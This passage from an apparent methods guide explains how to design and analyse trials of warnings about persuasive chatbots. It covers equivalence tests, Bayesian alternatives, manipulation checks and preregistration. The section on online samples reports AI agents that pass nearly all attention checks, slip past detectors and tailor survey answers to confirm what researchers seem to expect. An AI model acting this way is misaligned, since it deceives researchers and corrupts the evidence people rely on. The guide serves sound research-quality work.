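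A larger gain is possible if every participant has one conversation with the warning and one without. Differences in general persuadability then cancel out because each person is compared with themselves. In Lakens's formula for such designs, a higher correlation r between a person's two scores means a smaller error. The total number of people needed is (1 − r)/2 times the number needed with two separate arms. At a correlation of 0.5, ruling out a 5-point benefit could take 155 people instead of 620.

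People who see a warning before their first conversation may stay wary in the second, even though it has no warning. This would shrink the measured difference between the two conversations and make the warning appear useless. The bias favours the null claim, and recruiting more people does not reduce it. The researchers could put the unwarned conversation first for everyone, but then they could not separate the warning's effect from the effects of boredom or practice. The design is better suited to labels on individual messages, although readers may remember those too.

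Topics can also shrink the effective sample. Suppose 400 people discuss ten topics, 40 to a topic, and the researchers show the warning on five topics and omit it on the other five. People who discuss the same topic with the same chatbot tend to move by similar amounts. If the topic accounts for 5% of the variance, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The 400 people then give only as much precision as about 136 independent participants would, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.3 points.

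Randomising the warning within each topic avoids that loss, but precision is still limited if the warning works better on some topics than on others. Suppose its true effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points and the study covers four topics. The standard error for a claim about topics in general would then be at least 3/√4, or 1.5 points, however many people took part. Analysts who ignore this variation report an interval that is too narrow, which leads to false discoveries in ordinary tests and, in equivalence tests, to false claims that a protection doesn't work.

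Unreliable questionnaires also increase the number of participants needed. If half of the variance in the invented trial came from careless or inconsistent answers to a single question, averaging answers to four equivalent questions would reduce that part of the variance by three quarters. The standard deviation would fall from 25 to about 20 points, and the sample needed for a 5-point margin would fall from 310 to about 194 participants per arm.

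Noisy answers make a null claim harder to establish. If the margin is in standard deviations rather than points, they can also produce a false null claim, because noise inflates the standard deviation and so shrinks the measured effect. For example, when half of the variance is noise, a warning with a true effect of d = 0.20 will show up on average as d = 0.14, which is below a margin of 0.20.

### Bayesian alternatives

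Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each effect size is before the study, and use the data to update it to a posterior. Researchers can compare the posterior with the range between the two margins, called the region of practical equivalence (ROPE). They usually use the 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If this interval lies entirely inside the ROPE, they accept that the effect is practically zero. If it lies entirely outside, they reject that conclusion. Otherwise, they remain undecided.

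With a flat prior, which treats every effect as equally plausible in advance, the posterior interval has the same limits as the confidence interval. For the invented trial it runs from −3.9 to 5.9 points, so the researchers remain undecided. After the adjustment for earlier attitudes it runs from −2.6 to 4.6 and fits inside the region. If they used a 90% interval, they would always reach the same decision as with TOST. Unlike TOST, the posterior also gives the probability that the warning removes 5 points or more. Under the flat prior, this is about 5.5% before the adjustment and 1.6% after it.

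A more informative prior can change the decision. Suppose one researcher expects the warning to remove about 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, because other notices have worked. A sceptic expects 0 points, also with a standard deviation of 2. From the unadjusted trial, the first researcher gets a 95% interval from −0.2 to 5.9 and stays undecided. The sceptic's interval is −2.7 to 3.5, so the sceptic concludes that the warning makes no practical difference. Much of the evidence for that conclusion comes from the sceptic's prior. With 2,000 people per arm and the same averages, both intervals would end below 3 points and the researchers would agree.

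This is why *On the Decision-Theoretic Foundations and the Asymptotic Bayes Risk* (2025) describes the ROPE rule as fairly robust to the choice of prior. The paper also proves that, under one way of scoring mistakes, the rule becomes the best available as the sample grows. That is less reassuring for small studies, where the prior matters most.

Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, depend on the prior differently, and often more strongly, because it determines what the alternative hypothesis predicts. In the invented trial, suppose the alternative to an effect of exactly zero is that the effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is 1.2 if the curve has a standard deviation of 2 points, 2.1 if it is 5 points, and 7.5 if it is 20 points. The last is above 3, a common threshold for evidence worth reporting. A researcher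 can therefore strengthen the case against the warning by choosing an alternative that gives substantial weight to absurdly large effects.

Researchers can also calculate a Bayes factor that compares effects inside the margins with effects outside them. This avoids the implausible hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, but it can be misleading in small studies. In the version of the invented trial with 20 people per arm, the prior with a standard deviation of 20 points gives only a 20% probability that the effect is within 5 points of zero. The study raises that probability to 50%. The odds rise from about 1:4 to 1:1, so the Bayes factor is about 4 in favour of practical equivalence, even though the effect is as likely to be outside the margins as inside them.

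Harms and Lakens use an invented data set to show that the methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In it, 664 people with back pain either take a meditation class or wait, and pain falls by 1.9 mm more in the meditation group on a 100 mm scale. The margin is 9 mm in either direction. An equivalence test at the 1% level easily rejects effects as large as the margin, and the 95% posterior interval, from −4.2 to 0.3 mm, lies well within it. But the Bayes factor favours zero by only 2.95, which many researchers would treat as weak evidence.

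The equivalence test and the ROPE rule assess whether the effect is smaller than 9 mm, whereas the Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with the effect expected if meditation worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy. To interpret the Bayes factor, readers also have to decide how plausible each hypothesis was before the study. Someone who thought an effect of zero was four times as likely as the alternative before the study should think it almost 12 times as likely afterwards.

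Simulations have led to a longer dispute about which method suits small samples. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the ROPE rule and the Bayes factor for a region, with 50 to 500 people per group and margins of 0.1 to 0.3. With small samples, TOST and the ROPE rule never led to a finding of equivalence. They generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful, even at margins of 0.2 or 0.3. The Bayes factor led to a finding of equivalence more often, both correctly and incorrectly, and Linde and colleagues recommended it for studies that cannot recruit many people.

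Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations with each method's threshold set so that all had the same maximum rate of false equivalence claims. The Bayes factor's advantage disappeared, and both it and the ROPE rule performed almost identically to a good non-Bayesian test. Keeping the error rate at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold from 4 to 196, depending on the sample, the margin and the prior. With the usual thresholds of 3 and 10, the rate of false equivalence claims could exceed 60% at a margin of 0.1.

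Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that this has little bearing on how researchers use the methods, since they apply the usual thresholds. That describes practice fairly, but common use is a poor reason to rely on those thresholds for a null claim. An error rate of 60% would mean that researchers usually dismiss a warning whose benefit is exactly large enough to count as working.

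The priors in these simulations are also a poor fit for AI warnings. The middle prior assigns a 50% probability to an effect larger than 0.71 standard deviations. In the invented trial, that is almost 18 points, nearly twice the chatbot's whole influence. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, also conclude that Bayes factors for a region are biased towards equivalence. They suggest comparing a posterior or confidence interval with the region instead, which is the safer default for a small trial of a warning.

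For very small samples, Campbell and Gustafson recommend a non-Bayesian test that is more powerful than TOST. With this test, researchers can conclude equivalence if the observed difference is so close to zero that a result at least that close would occur less than 5% of the time if the true difference were as large as the margin. In one of their simulated examples, with groups of 40 and 26 people, TOST gives p = 0.054 and the recommended test gives p = 0.013. With larger groups, the two tests give nearly the same results.

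The extra power is not enough to make a tiny study informative. With 18 people per arm and a margin of 5 points, a result would count as equivalent under this test whenever the averages differed by less than about 0.6 points. That would happen about 6% of the time if the warning did nothing and 5% of the time if it removed 5 points, which is half of the chatbot's influence. A finding of equivalence would therefore barely help to distinguish between these two cases.

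## Checking that the study could have found a benefit

Suppose a team repeats the invented trial with 2,000 people per arm and finds a benefit of half a point. The 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points, which rules out a benefit of 5 points. The team then discovers that on most phones the warning appeared below the bottom of the screen, and few people scrolled down to it. The estimate would have been close to zero even if the warning protects everyone who reads it.

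Drug regulators would say this trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The term comes from ICH E10, an international guideline on control groups that the FDA publishes. According to the guideline, when a treatment fails to beat a placebo, either the treatment did not work or the trial could not have shown that it did.

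The guideline also describes an incentive problem. Because most mistakes hide differences, researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one. They still want to avoid noisy measurements, which widen the interval, but participants who ignore the treatment shrink the difference and make a null claim easier to reach.

### What must hold before a warning can show a benefit

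A warning can reduce the measured persuasion shift only if several things go right in order. Researchers can check each of them.

| What must hold | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the harm in this sample | Add an arm without the harmful behaviour | Attitudes in that arm move about as far as in the unwarned arm |
| Participants receive the warning | Log what each screen displayed and which version of the chatbot ran | Missing displays, or unwarned people who saw a similar warning |
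| They notice it | Ask what the notice was about | Warned people answer no better than unwarned people |
| They understand and believe it | Ask them to apply it to a new case, then ask whether they think it is true | Correct recall with a wrong application, or open disbelief |
| It tells them something new | Ask unwarned people what they believe about the chatbot | Most of them already believe what the warning says |
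| The outcome has room to move | Plot the scores before and after the conversation | Scores pile up at one end of the scale |

The proportions of participants who remain at each step multiply. If 70% of participants notice the warning, 80% of those understand and believe it, and half of those did not already know it, only 28% can benefit. If the warning reduces persuasion by 5 points for each person in that 28%, it lowers the average across all participants by 1.4 points, and a precise study with a 5-point margin will probably conclude that the warning doesn't work.

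Delivering an intervention as planned is harder with AI systems than with pills. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. The researchers described problems such as models that changed during a study and control groups that could easily get access to AI. In a trial of a warning about AI bias, the control group also receives a version of the warning if the chatbot mentions that it may be biased. Researchers can prevent model changes by using one saved version throughout, and can detect these unplanned warnings by reading a sample of the conversations. When several teachers deliver a lesson, EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, suggests specifying beforehand what the lesson should look like so that staff can spot deviations.

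Participants may also have learned the message before the study began. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024), a guide to non-significant results in survey experiments, gives the example of telling people at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic that the virus is dangerous. The information was powerful, but people already knew it, so an experiment would have found little effect. A null result for a warning about chatbots might similarly mean that one more warning adds little for people who have already heard several. It would not show that knowing the message fails to protect them. Kane suggests asking people how closely they have followed the topic before assigning them to groups, and estimating the effect among those who have followed it least.

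A ceiling effect can hide a warning's benefit even when participants read and believed all of it. Suppose the chatbot would push everyone 10 points towards its position and the warning would halve that. Participants who start at 95 on the 100-point scale can move only 5 points, so they end at 100 with or without the warning. If they make up 40% of the sample, the average benefit falls from 5 points to 3. A floor effect can occur in studies of overreliance, where few people may follow the AI's wrong advice even without protection. If only 4% do, a protection that halves that share lowers it by just two percentage points. Researchers can leave more room for a benefit to show by choosing topics on which opinions start near the middle of the scale, or tasks on which more people follow wrong advice.

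If a step between an intervention and its intended benefit fails, this can undermine a broad claim that the intervention does not work without undermining a narrower one. If a company's label is so small that people overlook it in both the study and the real product, the study correctly shows that the label, as displayed, does not protect users. It does not show that displaying the same information more prominently would fail.

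### What the different checks measure

Kane distinguishes three kinds of question that researchers call "manipulation checks". An instructional check, or screener, tests general attention, for example by telling people to choose a particular answer. A factual check tests whether people noticed the treatment, using a question about content that differed between the arms. A classic check measures the belief or feeling that the treatment was supposed to change.

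A trial of a warning needs to separate four outcomes:

- Noticing: can the participant say what the notice was about?
- Comprehension: can the participant pick out an example of the tactic it described?
- Belief: does the participant think that this chatbot was trying to change people's minds?
- Psychological effect: did the participant feel warier, or look for counterarguments?

Participants' answers help to explain a null result. If warned people recall the notice but are no more likely than unwarned people to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, they either disbelieved the warning or already knew what it told them. The unwarned group's answers show which is more likely. If the warning made people much warier but their attitudes still moved as far as those of unwarned people, the study is much better evidence that this kind of wariness does not protect people.

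A check can also fail because its question is a poor measure. Kane recommends testing whether answers correlate with characteristics that ought to predict them, such as age or education, since a question that correlates with nothing may be mostly noise. The treatment may also have been too easy to miss, for example if it only added one sentence to several paragraphs that everyone received.

Researchers can pass their manipulation check and still learn little about whether the belief protects anyone if the difference between the arms is small. Suppose 60% of warned people and 50% of unwarned people think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. With 200 people per arm, that difference is significant (p = 0.04), but the warning changed the minds of only about one person in ten. Even if the new belief made those people immune to a 10-point shift, the average shift would fall by just 1 point,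 the same benefit as in the original invented trial.

### When to ask

Asking people about a warning can act as a second warning. If the question comes before the final attitude measurement, it may remind warned participants to be careful and alert the others to what they missed. If it comes afterwards, some people will have forgotten the warning, and others may adjust their answers to fit the opinions they have just given.

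*No Harm in Checking* (Kane and Barabas, 2019) found little evidence that the position of factual questions alters treatment effects. This may not hold for questions about belief or wariness, which invite people to reconsider the conversation. The safest default is to measure attitudes first and ask about the warning immediately afterwards. A team that needs to ask about the warning before measuring attitudes can randomise the order and compare the results, or measure wariness in a separate group that never answers the attitude questions. Pilot studies help too. Kane describes one team that tested several ways of making people angry on one sample and used the most effective in its main experiment.

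Questions about participants, such as how much they trust AI, are harder to time. Blackwell and colleagues note that asking these questions before the treatment can prime people to see the treatment differently, and that some priming effects last for weeks. Asking them afterwards is worse if the treatment changes the answers. If the budget allows, asking them in a survey on an earlier day reduces priming and prevents the treatment from affecting the answers.

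### Why excluding people who fail a check spoils the comparison

When many people overlook a warning, excluding them from the analysis leaves a warned arm that is no longer comparable with the other arm.

Suppose each arm contains 100 attentive people and 100 inattentive ones. Attentive people follow the chatbot's arguments closely, so without a warning they shift more than inattentive people do. The warning reduces attentive people's shift by 4 points and has no effect on inattentive people, who overlook it.

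| Average shift in points | Unwarned arm | Warned arm | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attentive people | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 inattentive people | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Everyone | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| After excluding warned people who cannot recall the warning | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The warning works, and analyzing everyone shows its average benefit of 2 points. Excluding inattentive people from only the warned arm makes that benefit vanish, because the analysis then compares attentive warned people with all unwarned people, attentive or not. If attentive people had been harder to persuade than inattentive people, the same exclusion would have exaggerated the benefit.

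Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed the same problem with real data. They gave about 1,200 people a short biography of a Colorado judge and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. They then adjusted for how far each participant's politics seemed to be from the judge's, using a question asked after the biography. The effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among people who saw the judge as politically close, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26. The endorsement had changed how conservative the judge seemed, so the "close" group contained more conservative participants in one arm than the other.

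Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals adjusted for or selected on a variable that the treatment could have changed. About a quarter of the 75 excluded cases based on such a variable.

Equal numbers of participants failing a manipulation check in each arm is not enough to justify excluding them, though some researchers use this defense. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that it is insufficient because different kinds of people may fail in each arm. They repeated a survey experiment on public support for using nuclear weapons and kept everyone. Two of the arms had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%, but different kinds of people had failed. The full sample supported the original study's conclusion more strongly than the sample without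 them.

Aronow and colleagues also derive limits on the effect among people who would pass in every arm, but these limits can be very wide. If 10% of each arm failed and the shifts of those who passed followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, the true effect could be almost 11 points above or below the estimate even with unlimited data, a margin larger than the chatbot's whole influence.

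### Three sounder analyses

The simplest alternative is to analyse all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they noticed the warning. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the benefit of showing the warning to people like the participants, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether to display it. In the example, it gives the correct average of 2 points, but it cannot show how much the warning helps those who read it.

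A team that wants to study attentive people can select them before assignment. The treatment cannot influence answers given before it, so the arms remain comparable. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026; 13,053 people) found that two attention checks early in a study improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter approach, inviting only people who gave good answers in an earlier study. Stricter selection makes the experiment more sensitive but narrows the claim, since real users include many people who would have failed. The team can avoid narrowing the claim by keeping everyone and comparing the effect at different levels of earlier attention, though each subgroup is smaller.

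The last option is to estimate the effect among people who received the message, known as the complier average causal effect. The estimate is the average difference between the arms divided by the share of people who received the message because of their assignment. In the example, half of the warned arm noticed the warning and nobody in the unwarned arm saw it, so the estimate is 2/0.5 = 4 points, the true benefit for attentive people.

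This estimate requires random assignment and the assumption that the warning has no effect on anyone counted as not having received it. Aronow and colleagues caution that this assumption often fails with manipulation checks, because people may respond to a message they can't recall, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether they did. If the warning also reduced the shift by 1 point among people who failed the recall question, the average benefit would be 2.5 points and the formula would give 5 points for attentive people instead of 4. When some unwarned people receive the message anyway, the researcher must also assume that nobody does the opposite of what their assignment encourages.

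Dividing the effect by the share of people who noticed the warning also widens the interval. If half of the warned arm in the original invented trial had noticed it, the adjusted 90% interval of −2.1 to 4.1 points for everyone would become about −4.2 to 8.2 for those who noticed. The trial could not then rule out that the warning reduces the shift by 8 points among people who notice it.

### Extra arms that show what the study can detect

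Manipulation checks test the links one at a time, while a positive control tests several together by adding an arm that the researchers expect to show an effect. ICH E10 recommends a similar design for drug trials, in which one group takes the new drug, one a placebo and one a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was capable of detecting an effective drug. If neither beats the placebo, the researchers learn little about the new drug.

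The second result is common in some areas of medicine. The guideline lists depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials.

A trial of a warning could use disclosure of a chatbot's purpose and instructions as its positive control. This disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If it worked equally well in the invented trial, 310 people per arm would give about a 92% chance of a significant result. Seeing that effect would show that participants could be protected and that the scale could detect it.

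A positive control tests only the steps it shares with the intervention. If a full-page lesson that people must complete works, that does not show that they would notice a one-line label. Similarly, detecting the effect of a control that eliminates persuasion shows that the study can detect a 10-point benefit, but it could still miss a 5-point one. The most informative control therefore appears in the same place as the warning and has an effect close to the margin, although detecting a smaller effect takes more people. When a drug trial has no positive control, researchers can cite similar past trials that regularly detected effective drugs, but research on AI warnings has a much shorter history to draw on.

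It is also useful to include an arm without the harmful AI behaviour, to measure how much harm the intervention could prevent. Suppose participants shift 10 points after talking with a persuasive chatbot, and 8 points after discussing the same topic with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. Only 2 points of the shift come from the attempt to persuade. A warning against manipulation could prevent all of that harm, and the study would still rule out a 5-point benefit.

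The choice of comparison depends on the harm. An arm without a chatbot accounts only for drift, while a neutral chatbot also accounts for what people learn from ordinary information about the topic. In a study of overreliance, participants in the equivalent arm might work without AI advice, and in a study of sycophancy they might use a model that doesn't flatter. The estimate of harm is also uncertain. With 200 people per arm, a measured harm of 9 points would have a 95% interval from about 4 to 14 points. A small study may therefore leave it unclear whether a 5-point margin is most of the harm or about a third of it.

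### Inattentive people and AI in online samples

Many studies of AI persuasion recruit paid participants online, some of whom are inattentive. Kane reports that estimates of inattention in survey experiments often range from 15% to 40%. Researchers now worry that AI systems wrote some of the answers too. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has conflated autonomous AI agents that complete whole surveys with people who ask a chatbot for help.

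The largest direct measurement of the first problem found it to be rare. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Although 68% of these users had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of users accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. Most of the users also used other AI services, which the study did not cover, so their true rate of AI use may be higher.

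Particular studies can fare much worse. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they had not composed themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI or blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

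Estimates of how many online survey respondents are autonomous AI agents conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as agents and at most 1% on every other platform, and found that careless or dishonest humans were a much larger problem. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the objection that outside researchers cannot test the detector. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests. Between 6% and 41% of online respondents failed them, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some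 of those who failed online may have been inattentive humans, so these figures are better read as rates of suspect answers than as counts of agents.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks and could answer manipulation checks correctly. A study that keeps only people who pass may therefore keep the agents and lose some of the humans. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine agents, including three that run on a personal computer at no cost beyond electricity. No single check reliably caught all of them, but they differed most clearly from humans in their written answers. Studies of chatbot conversations have a small advantage here, because every participant has to write messages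 that researchers can inspect.

The effect of such respondents on a null claim is easy to calculate if their answers do not depend on the arm to which they belong. Let p be their share of the sample and δ the warning's true benefit for everyone else. The average benefit in the whole sample is then

(1 − p) × δ + p × 0 = (1 − p)δ.

A simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite gives the same result. When 10% of answers were AI-assisted, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations fell to 0.36. The next table applies the formula to a warning that truly removes 5 points, assuming the standard deviation stays at 25. The last two columns give the chance that a one-sided equivalence test with a 5-point margin will wrongly rule out a benefit of 5 points or more.

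| Share p | Measured benefit | Wrongly dismissed, 310 per arm | Wrongly dismissed, 2,000 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 8% | 16% |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 13% | 35% |
| 30% | 3.5 points | 18% | 60% |
| 40% | 3.0 points | 26% | 81% |

A larger sample makes the mistake more likely because it measures the diluted effect more precisely. To rule out a 5-point benefit for genuine, attentive participants, the interval must end below 5(1 − p) points, which is 3.5 points if p is 30%. The adjusted interval in the original invented trial ended at 4.1, so it would no longer rule out that benefit.

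AI agents that answer surveys can exaggerate an effect as well as dilute it. Westwood's agent could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it, which would make a useless warning look effective if the agent guessed that the warning was supposed to work. When the claim is about a warning in everyday use, human inattention should also be treated separately from automated answers. Real users skip warnings too, so some of the dilution from inattention belongs in the estimate. Dilution from automated answers does not, because an agent filling in a survey doesn't represent any user the warning could protect.

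## Preregistering a claim of no effect

A team could change whether a trial supports a claim of no effect by choosing the margin, the test, the adjustment for earlier attitudes or the exclusions after seeing the results. Preregistration makes this harder to do and easier to spot, because the team posts a dated public record of its hypotheses, sample size and analysis before it sees the data. Psychologists adopted the practice mainly to stop p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. But a team that wants a warning to fail can also try different analyses until one supports a claim of no effect.

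### How flexible choices produce a null

Suppose a warning cuts the chatbot's influence in half, by 5 points, and the team has 393 people per arm. An ordinary test then has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Each change in the table lowers that chance, and a team could give a respectable reason for any of them.

| Change to the trial | Chance of detecting the benefit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
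| Use one crude question, which raises the standard deviation from 25 to 35 points | 52% |
| Divide the 5% threshold by ten to correct for ten tests, although only one matters | 50% |
| Display the warning so that only half of the people notice it | 29% |
| Stop after 100 people per arm | 29% |

Dropping a planned adjustment also makes it easier to hide a benefit. If earlier attitudes explain 45% of the variance, the analysis has a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit with the adjustment, but only 80% without it.

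With an equivalence test, most of these tricks no longer help a team claim no effect, but displaying the warning badly still does. A team can also widen the margin after seeing the results, or choose among outcomes. If a warning improves five unrelated outcomes by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one of them passes an equivalence test at the 5% level is 23%. Early stopping causes a different problem, because a team that checks the confidence interval after each fifth of the sample, and stops as soon as it excludes the margin, raises its false equivalence rate from 5% to about 13%.

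Experiments with chatbots involve further choices, such as the model and its instructions, and these can change the result. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. The participants were AI models, which cost pennies to rerun, so a team testing people could not try nearly as many versions. It could still test several warnings in cheap pilots and use the one with the weakest effect in the main trial.

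There is some evidence that researchers prefer non-significant results when these suit them. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked at tests of whether randomly assigned groups of animals differed before the experiment began, for instance in body size. Researchers hope to find no difference, but chance alone should make 5% of such tests significant. Of 250 articles in behavioural ecology, only four (1.6%) reported a significant difference, when at least 12 or 13 should have. Chuard and colleagues introduced the term "reverse p-hacking" for manipulating data or analyses until a difference stops being significant. They looked for a cluster of p-values just above 0.05, which would have been a sign of reverse p-hacking, but did not find one. They think it more likely that researchers left unwelcome tests out of their articles.

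That study concerns checks on the groups, not main results, so it shows only that the preference exists. Money can strengthen the motive. *Unlucky Number 13?* (2020), a paper on manipulating statistical evidence, suggests that reverse p-hacking may occur in research influenced by industries that want weaker evidence of their products' harms. Replications are also open to reverse p-hacking. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien argue in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) that ordinary flexibility in design and analysis makes it easy to publish a false failure to replicate that still looks rigorous.

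### What to register for the invented trial

Suppose the team plans a new trial with 500 people in each of four arms. Three arms talk with the persuasive chatbot. One of these gets no warning, one gets the warning, and one, the positive control, gets a fuller disclosure of the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The fourth arm talks with a neutral chatbot. An adequate registration could read as follows.

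| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Warning | "This chatbot may try to change your opinion. Check its claims before you rely on them." It fills the screen for five seconds before the conversation. |
| Chatbot | The exact model version, the full instructions and settings, and the dates of use. |
| Pilots | Every warning and set of instructions the team tried, with the results. |
| Primary outcome | Change in attitude towards the chatbot's position, on a 0 to 100 scale, measured straight after the conversation. |
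| Margin | 5 points, because the regulator would not require a warning that leaves more than half of a 10-point shift in place. |
| Direction | Benefit only. The team will not claim that persuasion is unchanged. |
| Test and error rate | A regression that adjusts for the earlier attitude, with a one-sided equivalence test at 5%. An ordinary two-sided test at 5% comes alongside it. |
| Sample size | 500 people assigned per arm. This gives a 94% chance of ruling out 5 points if the warning does nothing, and 81% if it removes 1 point. |
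| Stopping | Recruitment ends at 2,000 people. Nobody compares the arms before then. |
| Exclusions | Two attention checks before assignment and no exclusions afterwards. If dropout differs between the arms by more than 5 percentage points, the team makes no null claim. |
| Checks on the warning | At least 80% of warned people can say what the notice was about. They are at least 20 percentage points more likely than unwarned people to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. |
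| Checks on the study | The persuasive chatbot moves people more than 5 points further than the neutral one, even at the lower end of the 95% interval. The fuller disclosure significantly reduces persuasion. |
| Other arms and outcomes | Only the comparison of warned with unwarned people can support the headline. Trust in accurate information is a secondary outcome, and the team will report it whatever it shows. |

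The entries on the chatbot and the pilots are adapted from items in Vaccaro's template. Vaccaro notes that trying fifteen prompts before registering one is often legitimate, but that readers need to know about it because the team may have kept the prompt that gave the result it expected. If a team uses an AI model to grade written answers, Vaccaro also asks for the grader's version and instructions.

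The sample size for a claim of no effect should be based on the equivalence margin. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead advises researchers without benchmarks to plan for an effect of d = 0.3 to 0.4, which it calls conservative. In the invented trial, that is 7.5 to 10 points, or most of the chatbot's influence. Planning for d = 0.3 at the guidelines' significance threshold of 0.005 gives about 296 people per arm, and a trial of that size would have only a 35% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit. The guidelines do suggest considering an equivalence test when the hypothesis is a null or small effect, which is the better approach here.

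The last item is the sentence the team will write for each possible result. Fixing these sentences in advance prevents the team from claiming more than a disappointing interval supports.

| Result | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 90% interval ends below 5; 95% interval includes zero | "The warning removes less than 5 points of persuasion and may not help at all." |
| 90% interval ends below 5; 95% interval lies above zero | "The warning helps, but it removes less than 5 points." |
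| 90% interval reaches 5; 95% interval includes zero | "The trial does not settle whether the warning helps." |
| 90% interval reaches 5; 95% interval lies above zero | "The warning helps, and it may remove 5 points or more." |
| 95% interval lies below zero | "The warning makes the chatbot more persuasive." |
| A check on the warning fails | "The trial does not show whether the warning would protect people who notice and believe it." |
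| A check on the study fails | "The trial could not show whether the warning works." |

The *Principles and Guidelines* also ask for the abstract to state whether a trial tested for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or was exploratory. Readers can then see at once when a null headline result comes from a trial designed to find a difference. If a team changes its outcome midway, the guidelines ask it to report results for both the original and the new outcome. They warn against looking for new outcomes after the first gives a null result.

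### Several arms and several outcomes

Suppose a team tests three labels (a small icon, a short phrase and a full sentence) against the same unlabelled arm. To claim that none of them works, the team must rule out a 5-point benefit for each one. It can run each test at the usual 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons. If any label truly has a benefit of 5 points or more, the team can make the false claim only by wrongly ruling out that label's benefit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

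Claiming that none of the three labels has an effect requires all three to pass their tests, which lowers power. With 310 people per arm, each label has an 80% chance of passing if it does nothing, but the chance that all three pass is only about 61%. Raising that to 80% takes about 450 people per arm. A team that relies on ordinary significance tests instead has an incentive to add labels, because each one justifies a stricter threshold and makes it easier to report that "no label had a significant effect."

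To claim that at least one label falls short, the team needs only one test to pass, so it does need to correct for multiple tests. If all three labels remove exactly 5 points, the chance that one or more appears to fall short is about 12%. Testing each label at 1.67% lowers that chance to 5% or less. Alternatively, the team can set the order of the tests in advance, test the icon first at 5%, and move to the next label only if the icon's test passes.

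The claim that the label changes nothing covers opinions, trust and willingness to share the text, and each of these outcomes needs its own margin and successful test. A claim about persuasion alone needs one test, provided the team named persuasion as the outcome beforehand.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. For a null claim, the early review may matter as much as the commitment, because reviewers can object to an overly lenient margin or a warning that participants are unlikely to notice while the researchers can still change the design.

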